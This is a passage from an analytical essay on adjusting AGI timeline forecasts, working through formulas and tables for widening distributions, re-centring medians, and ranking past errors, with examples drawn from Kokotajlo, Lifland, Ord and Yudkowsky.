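Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the date follows a normal curve with median *m* and standard deviation σ, either in years or on a logarithmic scale. The stated probability that AGI arrives by date *t* is

*p* = Φ((*t* − *m*)/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below *z* standard deviations from its centre. Widening by a factor *k* replaces σ with *k*σ and leaves *m* alone. Since (*t* − *m*)/σ is the same as Φ⁻¹(*p*),

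new probability = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*)/*k*).

For example, if a forecast gives a 10% probability of AGI by a certain date, that date is 1.28 standard deviations before the median. After the forecast is widened by a factor of 1.5, the same date is 0.85 standard deviations before the median, and the probability rises to 20%.

| Stated probability | Widened by 1.5 | Widened by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 12% |
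| 5% | 14% | 21% |
| 10% | 20% | 26% |
| 25% | 33% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 67% | 63% |
| 90% | 80% | 74% |

Widening a forecast moves the probability of AGI by a given date toward one half. A forecaster who gives 1% would have to raise it to 6%, and one who gives 50% would not change it.

Nobody has measured *k* for AGI forecasts. A value of 1.5 matches Gelman's rule of thumb, and professional economists needed about 1.4 to 2 at horizons of one to two years. The finance chiefs would have needed about 2.7 if their errors were normally distributed.

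Widening has a limited effect on the probability of AGI by any given date. With *k* at 1.5, the largest possible gain is about 10 percentage points, at the date with a stated probability of 11%. Individual years between that date and the 89th percentile lose probability. So when the chance of AGI by the 25th percentile rises from 25% to 33%, the whole increase comes from dates before the 11th percentile.

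### Three presidential terms

Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, which gives a 28% chance of AGI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The forecaster widens the running totals of 28%, 63% and 76% with the formula, then subtracts each widened total from the next to get the probability for each term.

| Period | As stated | Widened by 1.5 | Widened by 2 |
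|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 35% | 39% |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 24% | 18% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 9% | 7% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | 32% | 36% |

Widening raises the chance of AGI in the current term by 7 percentage points, and the chance that it is at least three terms away by slightly more. The added probability comes from the two terms in between. Widening also changes Kokotajlo's most likely term from the next one to the current one, without moving his median.

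The chance of AGI before January 2033 falls from 63% to 59%. Widening can therefore make "early" AGI either more likely or less likely, depending on whether "early" means this presidential term or the next two.

### A long timeline and a short one

The same thing happens when two forecasters with different medians consider the same ten years. For waiting times, the calculation uses the log spread, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the wait. The institute's experts had a median wait of 24 years and quartiles of 13 and 39 years, which fit a log spread of about 0.8. Widening by a factor of 1.5 raises it to 1.2.

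| Forecast | Event | Log spread 0.8 | Log spread 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-year median | AGI within 10 years | 14% | 23% |
| 24-year median | AGI more than 60 years away | 13% | 22% |
| 4-year median | AGI within 2 years | 19% | 28% |
| 4-year median | AGI within 10 years | 87% | 78% |

For the forecaster with the long timeline, widening makes both AGI within ten years and AGI more than sixty years away about 70% more likely. For the forecaster with the short timeline, it raises the chance that AGI takes more than ten years from 13% to 22%. The chance of more than sixty years in the long timeline rises by the same amount, also from 13% to 22%, because each period is two and a half times that forecaster's median wait.

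The 24-year median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the experts gave only an 80% chance. Multiplying their other figures by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is in the late 2050s. This calculation treats the panel's median answers as if one person had given them all. Widening these figures by a factor of 1.5 raises the chance by 2039 from 20% to 29%, but lowers the chance of AGI this century from 80% to 71%. Widening only the conditional dates would leave the 80% unchanged.

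### Re-centring as well

If past events typically took *r* times as long as forecast, re-centring multiplies the median wait by *r*. With both corrections,

new probability = Φ(ln(*t*/(*rm*))/(*k*σ)),

where *t* and *m* are now waiting times in years. The table applies time ratios of 0.7 and 1.4 to both forecasters. These are illustrative values, one for events that come somewhat early and one for events that come somewhat late.

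| Treatment | 24-year median: within 10 years | 24-year median: beyond 60 years | 4-year median: within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 14% | 13% | 87% |
| Widened only | 23% | 22% | 78% |
| Ratio 0.7 only | 26% | 6% | 94% |
| Ratio 0.7, widened | 33% | 14% | 86% |
| Ratio 1.4 only | 6% | 23% | 77% |
| Ratio 1.4, widened | 16% | 31% | 69% |

Re-centring can change the probability of early AGI as much as widening does, but it raises the probability in one tail and lowers it in the other. On the long timeline, a ratio of 0.7 nearly doubles the chance of AGI within ten years and halves the chance that it is more than sixty years away.

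In every row with widening, the long-timeline forecaster ends up with more than the original 14%, and the short-timeline forecaster ends up with less than the original 87%. To find how large a shift it would take to reverse this, set the corrected probability equal to the stated one:

ln(*t*/(*rm*))/(*k*σ) = ln(*t*/*m*)/σ.

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*m*/*t*)^(*k* − 1).

The corrected probability is higher than the stated one only if the time ratio is below this value. With a 4-year median, a ten-year date and *k* at 1.5, the value is the square root of 0.4, or 0.63, so the correction raises the probability of AGI within ten years above the stated 87% only if events typically arrive in less than 63% of the forecast time. With a 24-year median, the value is 1.55, so the correction raises the ten-year probability unless events typically take more than 1.55 times as long as forecast.

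A forecaster who thinks ratios of 0.7 and 1.4 are equally likely can average the two widened results. On the 24-year timeline, this gives a probability of 24%, almost the same as widening alone. Uncertainty about the direction of a bias therefore has about the same effect as widening the forecast slightly more.

### Years or ratios

These results depend on measuring errors as ratios. Measuring them in years gives a different answer, because some of the resulting dates are in the past. With the same 24-year median, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 years puts about 5% of the probability before today. Widening the distribution by a factor of 1.5 raises that to 14%.

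AGI by these definitions hasn't arrived, so the forecaster has to remove the probability assigned to past dates and scale up the rest. As a result, widening moves the median from 24 years away to 28, although nobody has found evidence of delay. It raises the chance of AGI within ten years only from 13% to 14%, because removing past dates eliminates nearly all of the early gain. On the logarithmic scale, the same widening raises that chance from 14% to 23%.

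The logarithmic scale avoids this problem, but widening on it moves the late limit of the interval by more years than the early limit. On the 24-year timeline, the 80% interval changes from 9–67 years away to 5–112 years away, so the early limit moves by less than four years and the late limit by 45.

Widening also raises the average waiting time from 33 years to 49, but it brings the most likely moment closer, from about 13 years away to about 6. Readers may therefore think the forecast has moved later or earlier, depending on which of these they look at. *AI 2027* caused this kind of confusion, because many newspapers treated the most likely year in its title as a median or a firm prediction.

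A wider forecast on this scale also shifts later more quickly if AGI doesn't arrive. If a forecaster starts with a 4-year median and two years pass without AGI or other news, the new median would be about 2.9 years from that point with a log spread of 0.8, and 4.2 years with a log spread of 1.2. The AI Futures Project made a related point when a reader asked whether another year of data would make it more certain. It expected so on average, but said it might become less confident if timelines lengthened, because the uncertainty would spread over more years in the late tail.

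Neither scale accounts for what people know about the next few months. The formula turns Kokotajlo's 10% chance of AGI within about a year into 20%. A forecaster with good evidence that no company is close could reasonably reject most of that increase and still widen the forecast for later dates, by using a smaller *k* for short horizons than for long ones.

### Counting uncertainty once

The spread of past errors should replace the stated spread, because past errors already include everything that made the dates uncertain. Suppose the stated log spread is 0.8 and past log errors have a standard deviation of 1.2. A forecaster who draws dates from the stated distribution and then adds a past error to each one gets a spread of

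√(0.8² + 1.2²) = 1.44.

That counts the uncertainty twice. On the 24-year timeline it gives a 27% chance of AGI within ten years, instead of 23%.

Forecasters can also correct a timeline with percentile ranks. An event's rank is the probability the forecaster had given to it happening by the time it did. If a forecaster gave a 10% chance of a milestone arriving by the day it arrived, its rank is 10%. A calibrated forecaster's ranks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, while an overconfident forecaster has too many ranks near 0% and 100%.

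Nine past forecasts might have ranks of 2, 8, 20, 35, 50, 65, 80, 92 and 98%, which divide the range from 0 to 100% into ten gaps. If the next forecast is exchangeable with these, its rank is equally likely to fall in any gap. Two of the gaps lie below 8%, so a stated 8% becomes 20%. A stated 2% becomes 10%, and a stated 50% stays at 50%. The formula gives similar results with *k* at 1.6.

The method avoids double counting because it ranks each outcome within the full distribution the forecaster stated. It also corrects each forecaster by the right amount. Someone whose intervals were already wide enough has evenly spread ranks, so the correction changes nothing. Unresolved forecasts can contribute too, since the rank of an event that hasn't happened yet must be above the probability the forecaster gave to it happening by now.

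Ranks reflect both bias and spread unless the forecaster separates the two. If we treat the superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI results in the institute's 2022 tournament as ranks, all four results came earlier than the median forecast. On a normal curve, they came an average of 1.40 standard deviations before the median, with a root mean square of 1.46.

If we keep the median, this implies a *k* of about 1.5, which raises a stated 14% to 23%. If we treat it as bias, we shift the whole distribution by 1.40 standard deviations, which raises the 14% to 63%. The domain experts did better, and the same two readings give 10% and 37% for them. The 10% is below the stated 14% because the experts' ranks were, if anything, too close to the middle for a forecaster with the right median.

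Four results are too few to tell whether the errors reflect bias or spread. Even if the results were independent, which they weren't, all four would fall on the same side of the median by chance one time in eight. But they show that whether we treat errors as bias or as spread can matter far more than the exact value of *k*.

### Should the median move?

Recent experience somewhat supports moving AGI forecasts earlier. Forecasters underestimated several benchmark scores, and some once-respectable AGI dates now look late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report that used the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much computing power AGI would need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the assumptions her contemporaries disputed held up well, but that a timeline centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". By 2022, Cotra had moved her own forecast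 to 2040.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because AGI has not arrived and the forecast can't yet be checked against an actual date. It relies on today's forecasters, who judge the 2050s implausible, and most of them have already changed their own predicted dates.

The evidence for moving forecasts later includes the many failed AGI predictions and the usual overruns of large projects. Some forecasters, such as Lifland, also have their own reasons. According to the AI Futures Project, his median for an AI that codes better than any human was 2030 when the group's model gave December 2028, because he had added time for mistakes in the model that he couldn't identify. By August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. He still adds time for such mistakes, but less, because the newer model has had more testing.

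His adjustments to the model's dates go in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project, in January 2026 he put automated coding a year and a half later than the model's date, but AI that matches top experts a year and a half earlier. He chose the earlier date because he thought the model left out ways AI would speed up chip manufacturing and the rest of the economy. A single time ratio for all AI forecasts would have been wrong for one of the two milestones.

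His colleague Brendan Halstead moved probabilities toward one half in a real forecast. It estimated when an AI would be so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's model gave a 70% probability by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%.

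Widening alone doesn't quite explain these numbers, because going from 70% to 60% requires a *k* of about 2.1 and going from 90% to 80% requires 1.5. Both fit if Halstead widened the forecast by about 1.3 and also moved it later, so that the chance of AGI by the model's median date was 44% instead of 50%. He did say that unknown problems should shift the median later.

Kokotajlo adjusted his forecast in the other direction, becoming slightly more confident because three ways of extrapolating to the coding milestone, from task length, revenue and the speed-up of programmers, gave similar dates. He also moved the model's date a month earlier, because AI's pace relative to *AI 2027* pointed to mid-2027. The agreement between the three methods is some evidence, but they share the same underlying model and the same person's guesses about its inputs. The group acknowledges that it may have chosen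 inputs that confirmed its views.

Humbali, a character in Yudkowsky's (2021) dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, makes a more general argument for later dates. He points out that a forecast with a later median spreads its probability over more years and so has higher entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is. He concludes that anyone who admits they might be wrong should move their median later.

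Yudkowsky replies that this proves too much. A median of 50,000 years has far higher entropy still, but it implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which nobody would call humble. The mathematics of the logarithmic scale supports him. The entropy of a lognormal waiting time is

ln *m* + ln σ + a constant,

so multiplying the spread by 1.5 raises entropy by exactly as much as multiplying the median by 1.5. Doubt about a forecast is a reason to increase its entropy, but entropy can't show whether to do it by widening or by delay. Yudkowsky does move his own dates slightly later, because he has noticed that events take longer than he expects. That is re-centring on a record of errors, although he gives no figures for it.

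The case for leaving the median alone is that forecasting biases often change direction, as they did for coal prices and electricity demand. AGI forecasters' revisions have reversed too. Kokotajlo's median fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. By January 2026, both medians were about three or four years later than at their earliest. Someone who extrapolated the earlier revisions at the start of 2025 would have expected the medians to keep falling.

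Kokotajlo's median for automated coding then changed direction again, moving from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. Other forecasters changed direction at about the same times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) compares people who had made at least two dated forecasts. Most moved their forecasts earlier in 2023 and 2024, and nearly all of those who revised in 2025 moved them later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised moved earlier. The comparison uses rounded dates and similar but not identical definitions, so it is good evidence of the direction of the revisions but poor evidence of their size.

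A forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it immediately. The same article accepts this principle but still treats other people's recent revisions as a reason to revise now. That makes sense if those people have evidence the author hasn't yet used, but a few recent revisions in the same direction don't justify adding a fixed number of years to a forecast.

Leaving the median alone is the best default of the three. The evidence for an earlier shift comes mostly from test scores, and the evidence for a later one mostly from published predictions and construction projects. Neither kind of evidence is close enough to AGI to establish a stable time ratio. The default could still be wrong, as it would have been for interest rates. A forecaster can allow for this by also trying ratios such as 0.7 and 1.4.

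### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord recommends wide distributions without using any record of past errors, mainly because well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, expected the full automation of remote work much later; his median forecast was 2045. Someone who gives a narrow range has to assume that many equally capable people are wrong, which Ord thinks is rarely justified.

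His other reason is that the individual experts are already very uncertain. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of AGI runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen", and that this conclusion would be closer to the truth than the summary "four years".

Disagreement among forecasters justifies some widening, and a 2017 exercise suggests how much. Eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median AGI dates of 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The waiting times from 2017 to those dates have a log spread of about 0.65. If each person's own distribution had a log spread of 0.8, the average of all eight would have a log spread of about 1.03, equivalent to widening by a factor of 1.3. The right *k* could be larger, because the differences between forecasters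 don't reflect errors they all share.

But averaging a forecast with other people's widens it and also moves its centre toward theirs. An equal mixture of the 4-year and 24-year timelines gives a 51% chance of AGI within ten years. Widening alone would have moved the first forecaster from 87% to 78% and the second from 14% to 23%. Most of the change to 51% comes from moving toward the other person's view, which is justified only if that view deserves equal weight. Yudkowsky rejects this step in the 2021 dialogue because he sees no reason to move toward an estimate if he has examined the reasoning behind it and found it invalid.

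One forecaster who replied to Ord gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. He said that taking other people's views into account made his distribution wider and its median later, but also raised his probability of very short timelines.

The same forecaster accepted that timelines should be broad but disagreed about what to do. He thinks most people should prepare for early AGI even if it isn't the most likely case. Fewer people are working on it now than will be later, it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one, and he expects early AGI to be more dangerous. Work aimed at short timelines would also be fairly useful if AGI came late.

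Ord agrees that governments and universities should do more to prepare for early AGI. But he suspects that specialists in AI risk focus too much on preparing for it and neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. Another reader doubted that the specialists were preparing enough, because he thought that much of their research on problems other than controlling AI assumes long timelines and that too few people are trying to delay AGI.

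Widening can lower or raise a project's value, depending on the forecast. If Ord's forecast needed widening by a factor of 1.5, his 20% chance would become 29%, and the book would keep 71% of its value instead of 80%. For the forecaster with a 4-year median, widening raises the share of its value that a ten-year project keeps from 13% to 22%. Ord's distribution probably needs less correction than most. He deliberately made it wide, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, so widening it again could count the same doubts twice.

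Ord's milestone also drew criticism because an AI that could take over the world might not appear in the same year as one that doubles the rate of scientific progress, and people could argue for years about whether either had arrived. Ord concedes this but says he knows of no precise definition that would help him estimate how long people have to prepare. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he lists fourteen mistakes people make about such forecasts, including treating AI research as simple hill-climbing (steady improvement in small steps). A timeline that extends a single trend leaves out the chance that progress will need a new approach. Multiplying its spread by *k* accounts for that chance only if the past errors came from forecasts that ran the same risk.
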